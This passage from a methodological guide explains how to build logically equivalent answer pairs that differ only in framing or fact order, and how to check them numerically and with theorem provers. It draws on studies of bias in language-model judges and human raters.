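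A logically equivalent rewording may still carry a new implication. Readers tend to take the item after the second "as" to be the standard, so "girls are just as skilled as boys" can imply that boys are better. Flusberg and colleagues report a similar pattern in statements of difference. In "cats use different hunting methods than dogs", dogs are the standard, and people see the group in that position as having more power and agency. "Cats and dogs use different hunting methods" avoids making either one the standard.

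Changing a sentence from active to passive voice preserves its truth if the new sentence still names everyone involved. "The nurse gave the patient the drug" is equivalent to "The patient was given the drug by the nurse", though the second puts the patient first. Dropping "by the nurse" leaves out who gave the drug. Sentences with "every" and "one" can also change meaning when they become passive. "Every doctor saw one patient" can be true of ten doctors with ten different patients, but "One patient was seen by every doctor" suggests a single patient.

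"The candle toppled" leaves out the person in "she toppled the candle" and would be true even if a draught had knocked the candle over, so the two sentences are not logically equivalent. In a 2010 study by Fausey and Boroditsky, cited by Flusberg and colleagues, participants assigned more blame and financial liability for an accident when the description named the person as the cause. That result does not show that people respond irrationally to equivalent texts, because only one of the texts identified who caused the accident.

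### Edits that add a claim

Some edits that seem to change only the tone also add a fact. A writer can find them by asking whether a reader who accepts every entry in the fact record could still object to the sentence. Suppose the record says that 30 of 50 schools adopted a new timetable last year and that their absence rate then fell from 8% to 6%.

| Edit | Example | What the reader could dispute |
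|---|---|---|
| Evaluative adjective | "An impressive 30 schools adopted it" | Whether 30 is impressive |
| "Only" | "Only 30 schools adopted it" | Whether anyone expected more |
| "Already" | "30 schools have already adopted it" | Whether this was early, and whether more will follow |
| Causal verb | "The timetable cut absence to 6%" | Whether absence would have fallen anyway |
| Added attribution | "Absence fell to 6%, according to the timetable's designers" | Whether the designers are the source |

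Adding "only" or "already" to a count implies a comparison with an expectation that the record does not contain. These words are easy to overlook because deleting them leaves the count unchanged. An attribution is acceptable if the source field supports it and both answers include it.

Changes of tense can add claims too. Flusberg and colleagues describe Sparkman and Walton's (2017) experiment on eating less meat. One group read that 30% of Americans make an effort to limit their meat consumption. Another read that, in the last five years, 30% "have now started to" make that effort. The second group became more interested in cutting down, but they had also read about a recent change. Someone who has limited meat for twenty years counts towards the first 30% but not the second.

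Other research in the same review compared past-tense findings with general statements. Readers judged "Group discussion improves lie detection" more important and more widely applicable than "Group discussion improved lie detection". This was reasonable because only the present-tense version makes a general claim.

A label can include a description that is easy to miss. People judged meat more negatively when it came from a "factory farm" than from a "humane family farm". These labels describe different conditions for the animals, so at most one is likely to fit a given farm. The difference between "rebate" and "bonus" is subtler. In research by Epley and colleagues, people spent more of an unexpected payment when it was called a bonus than when it was called a rebate. A rebate returns money that the person has already paid, while a bonus is extra, so whoever builds the answer pair needs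 to know which one the payment was.

### The transformations in *Inside the Unfair Judge*

Researchers who test language models as judges often make edits of this kind and describe them as changes to surface wording. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altered each answer in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. Seven models then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The next table shows the edits as they appear in the paper's worked example and the average change in score from Llama-3.1-8B. That model gave the unaltered answers a mean score of 5.84.

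| Transformation | Favourable edit | Change | Unfavourable edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Starts with "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | Starts with "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | Adds explanatory phrases | +0.16 | Shortens the answer | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Says 96% of reviewers rated it high-quality | −0.46 | Says 19% did | −1.56 |
| Authority | Adds an academic citation | +0.02 | Says no cited source supports the claims | −0.79 |
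| Sentiment | Adds scholarly words | +0.17 | Adds sarcasm and gloomy words | −0.07 |
| Refinement | Says the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Says it is unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Says an LGBTQ+ advocate provided it | −0.19 | Says a known extremist provided it | −0.94 |

Xu and colleagues maintain that these edits preserve the factual content and logic of the answer. For Prestige, Bandwagon, Refinement and Diversity, the original answer is unchanged, but the complete text that the judge reads makes an additional claim. For example, "Provided by a known extremist" is a claim about the author that could be false even if the original answer were entirely true. The altered text therefore entails the original, but not the reverse.

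The favourable and unfavourable versions are also not equivalent to each other. The same answer cannot have pleased both 96% and only 19% of the same group of reviewers. A framing pair would keep the 19% and match it with "81% of previous reviewers did not rate this response as high-quality". The Diversity versions cannot be repaired this way, because "an LGBTQ+ advocate" and "a known extremist" describe different attributes.

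The edits inside the answer raise smaller problems. In the worked example, the answer to a question about a man lying on moss says that moss and trees are "typically found in a forest". The shortened version drops "typically", which makes the claim stronger. The sarcastic version adds that the moss is damp. The citation, which a language model made up to look plausible, adds the claim that a particular publication supports the answer.

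Xu and colleagues recognised that a judge might reasonably treat the notes as evidence about quality. They asked three computer science graduate students to compare 250 original and altered answers for each of the Bandwagon, Authority, Diversity and Refinement transformations. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equivalent, the average ratings for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99. The researchers concluded that the models were overreacting to the notes.

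This is good evidence that the annotators did not think the notes made the answers worse. It is weaker evidence about how a person would score one version alone, because the annotators compared the versions and could see that the main answer had not changed, while the judge model saw only one version.

Some of the score changes are hard to explain as sensible use of evidence. The unfavourable Authority edit had its largest effect on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, where it lowered Llama's scores by 1.25 points. A judge that cannot check a medical claim might reasonably mark an answer down for missing sources. But the unfavourable Bandwagon note lowered scores most on CommonsenseQA, by 2.46 points, even though a judge could usually check those answers.

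The study is a useful test of whether attached claims sway a judge more than they should, but it does not test framing with equivalent answers. Anyone building answer pairs should not use its notes to make positive and negative frames.

### A four-sentence answer

Suppose someone asks whether a night train is worth taking. In this invented fact record, all 200 of last year's runs reached their destination, 180 on time and 20 late, with "late" defined as more than 15 minutes behind schedule. The train had a dining car on 150 runs. In a survey, 100 passengers answered yes or no to "Did you sleep well?", and 70 said yes. A ticket costs €60, compared with €80 for the day train.

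| Attribute | Positive frame | Negative frame |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | Of the night train's 200 runs last year, 180 arrived on time. | Of the night train's 200 runs last year, 20 arrived late. |
| Dining car | The dining car was present on 150 of the 200 runs. | The dining car was absent from 50 of the 200 runs. |
| Sleep | Of 100 passengers surveyed, 70 said they slept well. | Of 100 passengers surveyed, 30 said they did not sleep well. |
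| Price | A night-train ticket costs less than a day-train ticket, at €60 against €80. | A day-train ticket costs more than a night-train ticket, at €80 against €60. |

"On time" and "late" are contradictories here because of the 15-minute rule and because no run was cancelled. "Present" and "absent" need no extra definition. The sleep sentence keeps "not" because "slept badly" would misdescribe passengers who slept neither well nor badly.

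The price sentences are converses, and both favour the night train. The negative version uses the less attractive word, "more", but applies it to the day train, so it may lower ratings of the night train only slightly or not at all. "A night-train ticket costs more" would be more strongly negative, but false.

Each of the four attributes has its own sentence, which can be framed positively or negatively independently of the others, so the answer has 16 possible versions. To find out which attribute affects the ratings, a tester can start with the fully positive version and the four versions that have only one negatively framed sentence.

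## Reordering facts without changing what is said

A tester can reorder the sentences in the night-train answer as well as reword them. Reordering preserves logical equivalence because "P and Q" and "Q and P" are both true exactly when P and Q are both true. The same holds for any number of facts, as long as each sentence means the same thing wherever it stands, but many sentences in ordinary prose change meaning when they are moved.

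### "And" and the order of events

"She took the drug and recovered" and "She recovered and took the drug" report the same two events. The first version suggests that she took the drug before she recovered and that it helped, while the second suggests that she was already well when she took it.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained the difference without giving "and" a second meaning. He argued that listeners expect speakers to tell things in an orderly way, so they assume that events happened in the order they are told. *Implicating* (Bianchi, 2013) describes the sequence, on Grice's view, as an implicature, which is something readers infer from a sentence that is not part of its literal meaning. Grice treated the causal suggestion in "Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning" similarly.

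People can deny the order of events without contradicting themselves, as in "She took the drug and recovered, but not in that order", which is one sign that he was right. *Applying the maxims*, a page of course notes, gives the example "Bo walked to his desk, sat down, and got up". People tend to call this sentence true even if Bo did those things in another order.

Replacing "and" with a full stop does not remove the suggestion of sequence. Blakemore and Carston point out in *The Pragmatics of Sentential Coord. with And* that the expectation of orderliness applies equally to separate sentences. But this expectation covers only sentences that narrate events. "The ticket costs €60 and the train has a dining car" describes two standing facts, and nobody would infer a sequence from it. Standing facts are therefore easier to reorder than events.

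Wilson and Sperber (1998) defend a rival view in *Pragmatics and time*. They agree with Grice that listeners work out the sequence from context, but treat it as part of what the speaker states, so a wrong sequence can make the statement false. This view more easily explains longer sentences. "If she took the drug and recovered, the drug may have cured her" is reasonable, but not if "took the drug" and "recovered" are swapped. That difference is hard to explain if the sequence plays no part in what the "if" clause states.

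The drug sentences are a bad pair on either view, so a builder does not have to settle the dispute. On Grice's view they are logically equivalent but not informationally equivalent, and on the rival view they are not logically equivalent.

Dates keep the timeline the same when sentences are reordered. For example, "She took the drug on 3 May" and "She had no symptoms on 10 May" can appear in either order. A reader may still infer that the drug worked, perhaps more readily when the drug comes first. It is therefore safer to move linked events together and keep them in chronological order in both answers.

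### "But" and the direction of an argument

"The drug is effective but expensive" and "the drug is expensive but effective" are true in the same situations. Blakemore explains in *Denial and Contrast* that linguists generally assume a sentence such as "Tom has come but he has brought his dog" is true if and only if both halves are true, just as with "and". Yet a doctor who calls a drug "effective but expensive" is probably advising against it, while "expensive but effective" is probably a recommendation.

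In *Slovenian Lectures*, Ducrot explains "but" as linking two halves of a sentence that support opposing conclusions. In "Peter does not know all wines, but he knows some", the first half plays down Peter's knowledge and the second plays it up. The half after "but" usually carries more weight, so swapping the halves reverses the conclusion that the whole sentence supports.

The swap therefore changes the argument as well as the order. Comparing "effective and expensive" with "expensive and effective" tests order more cleanly. Another option is to compare "expensive but effective" with "effective, although expensive". The expense is the concession in both, but the facts appear in opposite orders. This comparison is less clean, because a concession at the end of a sentence can sound like a warning.

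"But" can also add a claim. "The clinic is small but clean" suggests that small clinics are often dirty, which is unlikely to be in the fact record.

### Words that depend on an earlier sentence

Some words take part of their meaning from the sentences before them. Moving a sentence that contains one can change a fact without changing a word:

| Dependent word | Original text | Problem after a move | Repair |
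|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | The day train costs €80. The night train costs €60. It has a dining car. | If the first two sentences switch places, "it" means the day train | The night train has a dining car. |
| "Therefore" | The line has a single track. Trains therefore wait at passing points. | After a sentence about prices, "therefore" gives the wrong reason | Trains wait at passing points because the line has a single track. |
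| "However" | Of 200 runs, 180 arrived on time. However, 50 had no dining car. | After another unfavourable fact, "however" signals a contrast that isn't there | Delete "however". |
| Scope | These figures cover last winter. Twenty runs arrived late. | If the second sentence moves to the front, readers may think it covers the whole year | Twenty of last winter's runs arrived late. |

A writer reordering facts can usually delete "however" without changing the facts on either side. Deleting "therefore" loses information, because the word means that one fact follows from another. If the fact record supports that link, both facts should go in one sentence that moves as a unit. Wording such as "also", "the other 20" and "this figure" needs checking too, because it depends on what came before.

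### A procedure for reordering

1. Split the answer into sentences that each make sense alone. Replace pronouns with nouns, and repeat the population and time window where a sentence needs them.
2. Mark which sentences must precede others. An earlier event should come before a later one that readers might link to it, and a definition should come before the term it defines.
3. Permute only the sentences that are free to move.
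4. Copy the sentences into the new order without editing them.
5. Read each version from the top and check whether any sentence now suggests something it did not suggest before.

*Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) used passages whose sentences began as independent hints, so reordering them did not change the meaning. The order still had a small effect on how well language models answered questions.

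When text is harder to split, a builder can swap two large blocks. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) did this with clinical notes about children with suspected appendicitis, because fully random shuffling would have made the notes incoherent. The accuracy of several language models fell after the swap. Most sentences still have the same sentences before and after them in a block swap, so the builder can focus on checking where the blocks meet and any words that refer back to the other block.

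The rule against editing in step 4 matters because wording can change the size of an order effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b model two blocks of text that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favoured the first block in all ten conditions. Moving a word's block from second place to first multiplied the odds of the model choosing that word by about 1.4 in one condition and 5.9 in another, depending on the labels and phrasing. The test used only 13 word pairs, and the blocks contradicted each other, unlike the facts in a sound answer. Still, a builder who edits the wording of only one version may change the effect being tested.

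### Five facts and 60 orders

Here is a version of the night-train answer with two favourable facts, two unfavourable ones and a definition:

| Label | Sentence | Side |
|---|---|---|
| D | A run counts as late if it arrives more than 15 minutes behind schedule. | Neutral |
| L | Of the night train's 200 runs last year, 20 arrived late. | Unfavourable |
| C | The dining car was absent from 50 of the night train's 200 runs last year. | Unfavourable |
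| S | Of 100 night-train passengers surveyed, 70 said they slept well. | Favourable |
| P | A night-train ticket costs less than a day-train ticket, at €60 against €80. | Favourable |

Five sentences can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The only constraint is that D must come before L, so that readers know what "late" means when they reach it. Switching D and L turns every allowed order into one that is not allowed, and vice versa, so half of the orders, or 60, are allowed. If D had to come immediately before L, the two would move as one unit and only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders would remain.

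Most of the 60 orders would make a poor test because they mix the good and bad facts together. A better test would compare two orders, one with the good side first and the other with it last. The first answer could be S, P, D, L, C, which starts with good sleep and ends with the missing dining car. Reversing it gives C, L, D, P, S, which breaks the constraint by putting L before D. Switching those two gives C, D, L, P, S, a valid order that starts with the missing dining car and ends with good sleep.

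These two orders can still hide an effect. Suppose a favourable opening adds a points to the rating and a favourable ending adds b points. The first answer has the favourable opening and the second has the favourable ending, so the gap between them is a − b. If both ends matter equally, the gap is zero. Two more orders solve the problem:

| | Favourable ending | Unfavourable ending |
|---|---|---|
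| **Favourable opening** | S, C, D, L, P | S, P, D, L, C |
| **Unfavourable opening** | C, D, L, P, S | C, S, P, D, L |

The gap between the orders S, C, D, L, P and C, S, P, D, L is a + b. Half the sum of the two gaps is a, and half their difference (second minus first) is b. This assumes that the two effects add up and that the order of the middle sentences makes little difference.

### Evidence that order changes judgements

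Some of the best recent evidence comes from criminal cases. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order, and participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, then gave English translations of the six cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 720 trials per model under the basic instructions. Some raters judged guilt only at the end, while others also judged it halfway through. The table shows the average final ratings.

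| Rater | Ratings given | Incriminating part last | Exonerating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | One | 5.38 | 4.54 | 0.84 |
| Humans | Two | 5.77 | 4.00 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 4.77 | 3.54 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 6.04 | 4.24 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 5.02 | 4.79 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 5.35 | 4.75 | 0.60 |

Every gap shows a recency effect, meaning that later evidence counted for more. The rows with one rating are closest to a test of answer pairs, where a rater normally reads the whole answer and scores it once. In those rows, GPT-5.2 showed only a small gap. Bessis and colleagues report a significant order effect for GPT-5.2, but that result combines both procedures.

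Changing the instructions did not consistently reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating increased its effect by 0.39 points.

Other human evidence also suggests that the effect of order depends on when people judge. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence did. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no significant order effect, but there were only about 39 of them per order, so the study could have missed a modest effect like the one in the legal ratings above. A tester should ask for a single rating after the whole answer,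 since ratings along the way seem to make order matter more.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. It changed the order in which models received clinical evidence over several turns, and 29.0 to 52.9% of final outcomes changed. Some models submitted a diagnosis early, so they had not always seen the same evidence in both orders. Among pairs of runs that had received the same evidence by a set point, the figure was 6.2 to 20.6% for all models but one. A rater who gets a complete answer at once cannot stop the evidence early.

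Position within a text can also affect how a model compares two documents. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in Wikipedia passages and asked seven models to score each passage's similarity to the original from 0 to 100. In 31 of 42 settings, scores depended on whether the altered sentence was in the first or second half. With the original surrounding text, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 scored passages with early changes up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, than those with late changes. The difference was at most about one point for the other models, and position had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

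Here the earlier material had more influence, the opposite of the legal results. The tasks are very different, but the contrast is a good reason to test both the beginning and the end of an answer instead of assuming that the last fact matters most.

### Separate ratings and side-by-side choices

The order of facts within an answer is a separate variable from the order in which a judge sees two answers. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, shows why a tester should not treat ratings of single texts and choices between two texts as the same measurement. He wrote 200 pairs of job candidate descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair contained the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one began with the positive ones and the other with the negative ones.

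When models rated each description separately from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave both the same score in 67.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 77.5%. GPT-4o scored the description that ended with the positive adjectives higher in 23% of pairs and the other higher in 9.5%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, these figures were 59% and 1.5%.

The results changed when the models saw both descriptions together and had to choose a candidate. GPT-4o chose the one whose positive adjectives came first in 65.5% of pairs, Gemini split evenly, and Claude refused to choose because the candidates were identical. A tester measuring how order affects a single answer's score should therefore collect separate ratings. Side-by-side tests also need to balance which answer the judge sees first.

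## Checking numbers and logic by computation

A program can compare the numbers in two answers, and a theorem prover can test whether each answer follows from the other. Both methods apply the same rules to every pair, which makes them useful for large sets, but they depend on a person or model correctly turning the prose into numbers or formulas.

### The numeric consistency test

The test takes two answers and their fact record:

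1. Extract every quantity from each answer, with its unit, population, outcome and time window. Include quantities in words, such as "none" and "half as many". Leave a field blank if the answer does not state it.
2. Normalise the quantities. "90%", "9 in 10" and "180 of 200" all become a share of 0.90. Mark relative changes as ratios, since they are not shares.
3. Match each quantity to an entry in the fact record. The population, outcome and time window must agree, and the share may differ from the recorded one only by rounding.
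4. Compare the two answers. Shares for the same outcome must be equal, and shares for complementary outcomes must add up to 1 within a rounding tolerance.
5. Flag any quantity that has a blank field, no matching entry or no counterpart in the other answer.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses a similar record to check figures written by language models. Each entry holds an indicator, entity, time, value and unit. A number counts as verified only if the model links it to an entry and the value matches under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding. Every other number is unverified by default. The same default suits answer pairs, because a person should check any quantity that the program cannot match to an entry.

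The table below shows one sound pair and three faulty ones. The first three rows use the invented trial of 200 adults, and the last uses one with 200 adults on each of two treatments.

| Pair | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years. | Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 10% died within five years. |
| Changed denominator | As above | Of the 190 adults who finished the treatment, 6% died within five years. |
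| Missing time window | As above | Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 10% died. |
| Relative figure | Of 200 adults on each treatment, 90% survived at least five years on the old one and 95% on the new one. | Of 200 adults on each treatment, half as many died within five years on the new one as on the old one. |

The test produces these values:

| Step | Sound | Changed denominator | Missing time window | Relative figure |
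|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from A | 90%, 200 who began, alive, 5 years | Same | Same | 90% (old) and 95% (new), 200 each, alive, 5 years |
| Extract from B | 10%, 200 who began, dead, 5 years | 6%, 190 who finished, dead, 5 years | 10%, 200 who began, dead, blank | "Half as many", 200 each, dead, 5 years |
| Normalise | 0.90; 0.10 | 0.90; 0.06 | 0.90; 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.95; ratio of 0.50 |
| Match to record | Both match | B has the wrong population | B has no time window | B gives no share |
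| Compare | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 | 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 | B should give 0.10 and 0.05 but gives neither |
| Result | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Adding up the shares would have missed the missing time window, because the shares in that pair still sum to exactly 1.00. It could also have missed the changed denominator by chance. If 19 of the 20 deaths had been among the 190 adults who finished, 10% of that group would have died, and the sum would again be 1.00.

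The relative figure is accurate, since 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. A program that accepted any number it could calculate from the record would pass it. But readers cannot calculate the number of deaths from the ratio alone, so the program should accept a ratio only if the other answer includes the same ratio.

### Rounding tolerance

A whole percentage can be off by up to half a point because of rounding, so two of them can be off by up to one point together. More generally, let p and q be complementary percentages, and let u and v be the units of their last printed digits. Rounding can explain a gap only if:

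|p + q − 100| ≤ (u + v)/2

For "89.5% survived" and "11% died", u is 0.1 and v is 1, so the limit is 0.55. The actual gap is 0.5, which rounding can explain.

Anyone writing new pairs should still make the percentages add up to exactly 100. The tolerance is more useful for checking pairs that other people built, where it separates rounding mismatches from larger errors.

But the tolerance can hide a mistake. If the record has 20 deaths, "11% died" is wrong, even though 90 and 11 add up to 101, which is within one point of 100. Comparing the percentage with the record reveals the mistake, because 11% is a full point from the true 10% and rounding allows only half a point.

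With three or more categories, requiring percentages to add up to exactly 100 would reject many correctly rounded answers. For example, three equal groups round to 33% each, which adds up to 99%. *On Rounding Percentages* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1979) reports earlier findings that rounded percentages add up to 100 only about three-quarters of the time with three categories and two-thirds of the time with four. With c categories, rounding to whole percentages can move the total up to c/2 points away from 100.

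Some percentages are impossible for the stated number of people. *GRIM*, a guide to the R package scrutiny, explains how to test for this. Shares of 200 people move in steps of 0.5 percentage points, so "93.7% of the 200 adults survived" cannot be right. In the invented trial, 93.7% is the survival rate of the 190 adults who finished, 178 of whom survived. The test therefore detects the changed denominator from a single answer. It cannot rule out any whole percentage for a group of 100 or more.

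### Extraction errors

An extraction error can make the whole calculation wrong. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from a trial that split 40 patients into two groups. Severe mouth inflammation occurred in 25% of one group, or 5 of 20 patients. GPT-4 recorded 25 events and left out the group size.

The extractor must also identify what each number describes. *CQE* (2023) treats this as a separate task, alongside finding values, units and changes. Shortening "adults who finished the treatment" to "adults" would remove the evidence that the denominator had changed.

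Models seem better than fixed rules at reading the text, but code is better at converting the numbers and does so reliably once it has the right quantities. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested models and code on 1,500 pairs of scientific sentences and summaries. A small language model trained for the task correctly accepted 96.7% of the faithful summaries, but only 36.5% when Zhang rewrote their quantities in equivalent forms, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K or a percentage as a fraction.

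Zhang's rule-based checker did poorly overall, though. Its macro-F1, an average score across five types of verdict where 1 is perfect, was 0.537, compared with 0.973 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap was wider for errors such as attaching a value to the wrong thing or changing its time period, where the scores were 0.358 and 0.959. Language models wrote and labelled the benchmark, which may favour other language models, but 94% of the labels matched human judgments in a check of 50 items.

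It makes sense to have models extract the quantities and code do the arithmetic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that does this for scientific papers. Two models from different families each list the numerical statements to check and, for each one, quote at least eight consecutive words containing the number. The system proceeds only if both models and a further reading agree on the number. Quoting is easy to adopt for answer pairs and lets a person compare each extracted field with the words it came from.

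The rules for what counts as a change also have to suit the purpose. The checker in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) looks for facts that AI rewriting tools have altered. It ignores the loss of a word such as "nearly", but a checker for answer pairs would have to flag it, because words of approximation must match. It also flags "twenty years" as a change from "two decades", although they are equal. In an audit of 40 development pairs, 26 of its 31 flags were correct, and it failed to extract two altered items. The AI assistant that wrote the checker also did the audit, so these figures are only a rough guide.

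Even when extraction is perfect, the numeric test doesn't check non-numeric differences. "10% died within five years, most of them in great pain" and "only 10% died within five years" both have the same numbers as "10% died within five years", so the test would pass either one as a partner for "90% survived at least five years".

### Proving each answer from the other

For a stronger check, the builder translates both answers into a formal language and tests whether each follows from the other. The builder can use a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. To test whether answer B follows from answer A, the builder gives the solver the background assumptions, A, and the denial of B. If no values satisfy them all, B must be true whenever A is. The builder then swaps A and B and repeats the test.

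Two answers are equivalent only if each implies the other, so both directions need checking. "90% survived, and most of them returned to work" implies that 10% died, but "10% died" does not imply that most survivors returned to work. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical statements, noting that a check in only one direction misses either additions or omissions. *AIProver* (2026) records the two results separately and gives half credit to a statement that is provably stronger or weaker than the correct one. A builder should also keep both results, because they show which answer, if either, is stronger.

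For the survival pair, four whole numbers describe the 200 adults:

- s is the number who survived at least five years.
- d is the number who died within five years.
- b is the number who belong to both groups.
- r is the number who belong to neither.

None of these can be negative, and b cannot exceed s or d. The background axioms are:

1. s + d − b + r = 200. The population is 200 adults.
2. b = 0. Nobody both survives and dies within the window.
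3. r = 0. Everyone either survives or dies within the window.

The positive answer is s = 180, and the negative answer is d = 20. Axioms 2 and 3 reduce axiom 1 to s + d = 200. If s = 180, then d must be 20, and if d = 20, then s must be 180. The solver finds no exception in either direction, so the answers are equivalent.

Without axiom 3, the proof fails. The remaining axioms give s + d + r = 200, so s = 180 leaves 20 people to divide between d and r. The solver could return s = 180, d = 12 and r = 8. These values fit the positive answer but not the negative one. The reverse proof fails too, since d = 20 allows s = 172 and r = 8.

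The missing axiom has to be written down, even if it may seem obvious, because "survived" and "died" are meaningless labels to a solver. The counterexample matches the earlier case in which the researchers had lost touch with eight patients. Omitting axiom 2 instead allows s = 180, d = 25 and b = 5, which could happen if both answers counted five people who died on the last day.

The proof applies only to the reading that the formulas express. If readers take the numbers as minimums, the formulas become s ≥ 180 and d ≥ 20, and the solver can return s = 190 and d = 10, which satisfies only the first formula.

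The axioms must also leave out the facts stated in the answers. If a builder enters the whole night-train record as axioms, including its 180 punctual runs and its €60 ticket, the solver can prove both "180 of the 200 runs arrived on time" and "a ticket costs €60" from the axioms alone. Each sentence then follows from the other, so the solver wrongly reports them as equivalent. Contradictory axioms are even worse, because anything follows from them. The builder should first confirm that some set of values satisfies all the axioms.

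### SemantEq and BEq+

The same problem arises when researchers grade formal translations of mathematics. In Lean, a proof assistant, they can compare a model's translation with a trusted reference by trying to prove each from the other. But Lean has a large library of proven theorems, so "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" count as logically equivalent because a prover can establish each without using the other.

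*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, which limits this by trying only a fixed list of proof strategies. BEq+ still makes mistakes. In one pair, the reference said that two closed sets with no points in common have open neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The candidate said only that two closed sets with no points in common are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the pair as equivalent after proving the reference from a library theorem.

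*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) allows only proofs that transform one statement into the other. Each step may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken a statement, for example by dropping one of two claims. Because weakening loses content, a chain of steps must also lead back to the first statement.

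Li and colleagues compared their automatic search, SemantEq-Eval, with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a benchmark of formal translations with human labels. Precision is the percentage of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall is the percentage of equivalent pairs that the program accepts.

| Labels | Program | Precision | Recall | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq-Eval | 100.0% | 51.4% | 0 |
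| Original | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% | 8 |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 100.0% | 65.6% | 0 |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% | 10 |

Li and colleagues revised 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed most of those pairs because their own programs had not accepted them, so the original labels are a fairer basis for comparison. SemantEq-Eval scores higher with both sets of labels, though only slightly on recall. Even with the revised labels, it rejects about a third of the equivalent pairs, so a rejection does not show that two statements differ. Li and colleagues also report one wrong acceptance on a part of the benchmark that they did not score, so the perfect precision does not extend to that part.

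Four audits keep SemantEq-Eval from accepting proofs that ignore the other statement. To see what each one contributed, Li and colleagues removed them in turn and ran the program on 100 non-equivalent pairs:

| Audit removed | What the audit does | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Relevance | Rejects a pair if the program can prove part of one statement without the other, unless the other also asserts that part | 19 |
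| Proof-term grading | Rejects proofs that use library facts of a kind not permitted | 8 |
| Explosion check | Rejects proofs that derive their conclusion from a contradiction | 3 |
| Replay | Repeats the proof steps without the other statement and rejects the proof if they still work | 2 |
| All four | | 35 |

BEq+ wrongly accepted 54 of the same pairs. Li and colleagues built half the pairs to test these weaknesses and included all ten of BEq+'s known errors, so this count does not estimate its usual error rate.

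Of the 19 mistakes made without the relevance audit, 15 were pairs in which one statement contained an extra claim. A simple example is "the square root of 2 is irrational" paired with "the square root of 2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4". Because the extra claim is true and easy to prove, an ordinary proof of equivalence succeeds even though the statements differ in content.

Stronger provers make the audits more important. Li and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol write proofs for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. When the prompt allowed any valid proof, the model proved both directions for 45 of the non-equivalent pairs. A separate program that audits finished proofs rejected all 45. With the best prompt, the audit program accepted 330 of the equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval. It accepted none of the non-equivalent pairs, but this is partly due to selection, since 88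 of them were reviewed because the programs had not accepted them in both directions.

### Applying the audits to prose

Someone checking answer pairs can use two of these audits without Lean. In the replay audit, the checker deletes answer A and has the solver try to prove B from the axioms alone. If it succeeds, the axioms contain too much. In the explosion check, the checker tests whether each answer can be true together with all the axioms.

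The scores for SemantEq-Eval and BEq+ do not apply to ordinary prose. Both programs start with two formal statements and a library that defines every term, and a pair of prose answers has neither. No library contains a theorem relating "safe" to "dangerous", so the builder has to supply that link as an axiom. If the axiom says that every path is either safe or dangerous, the solver will treat "safe" and "not dangerous" as equivalent, even though "safe" and "dangerous" are contraries and a path could be neither.

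Translating answers into logical formulas also removes some of what readers respond to. For example, "effective but expensive" and "expensive but effective" become the same formula, so a prover cannot detect that they suggest opposite conclusions.

### Errors in translating prose into formulas

A prover can only check the formulas it is given. In a group of 200 adults, d might stand for the number of deaths from any cause. If a model translates "10% died of the disease within five years" as d = 20, it treats deaths from the disease as all deaths, and the prover will accept a faulty pair. If the model writes d = 10 for "10% died", the prover will reject a sound pair.

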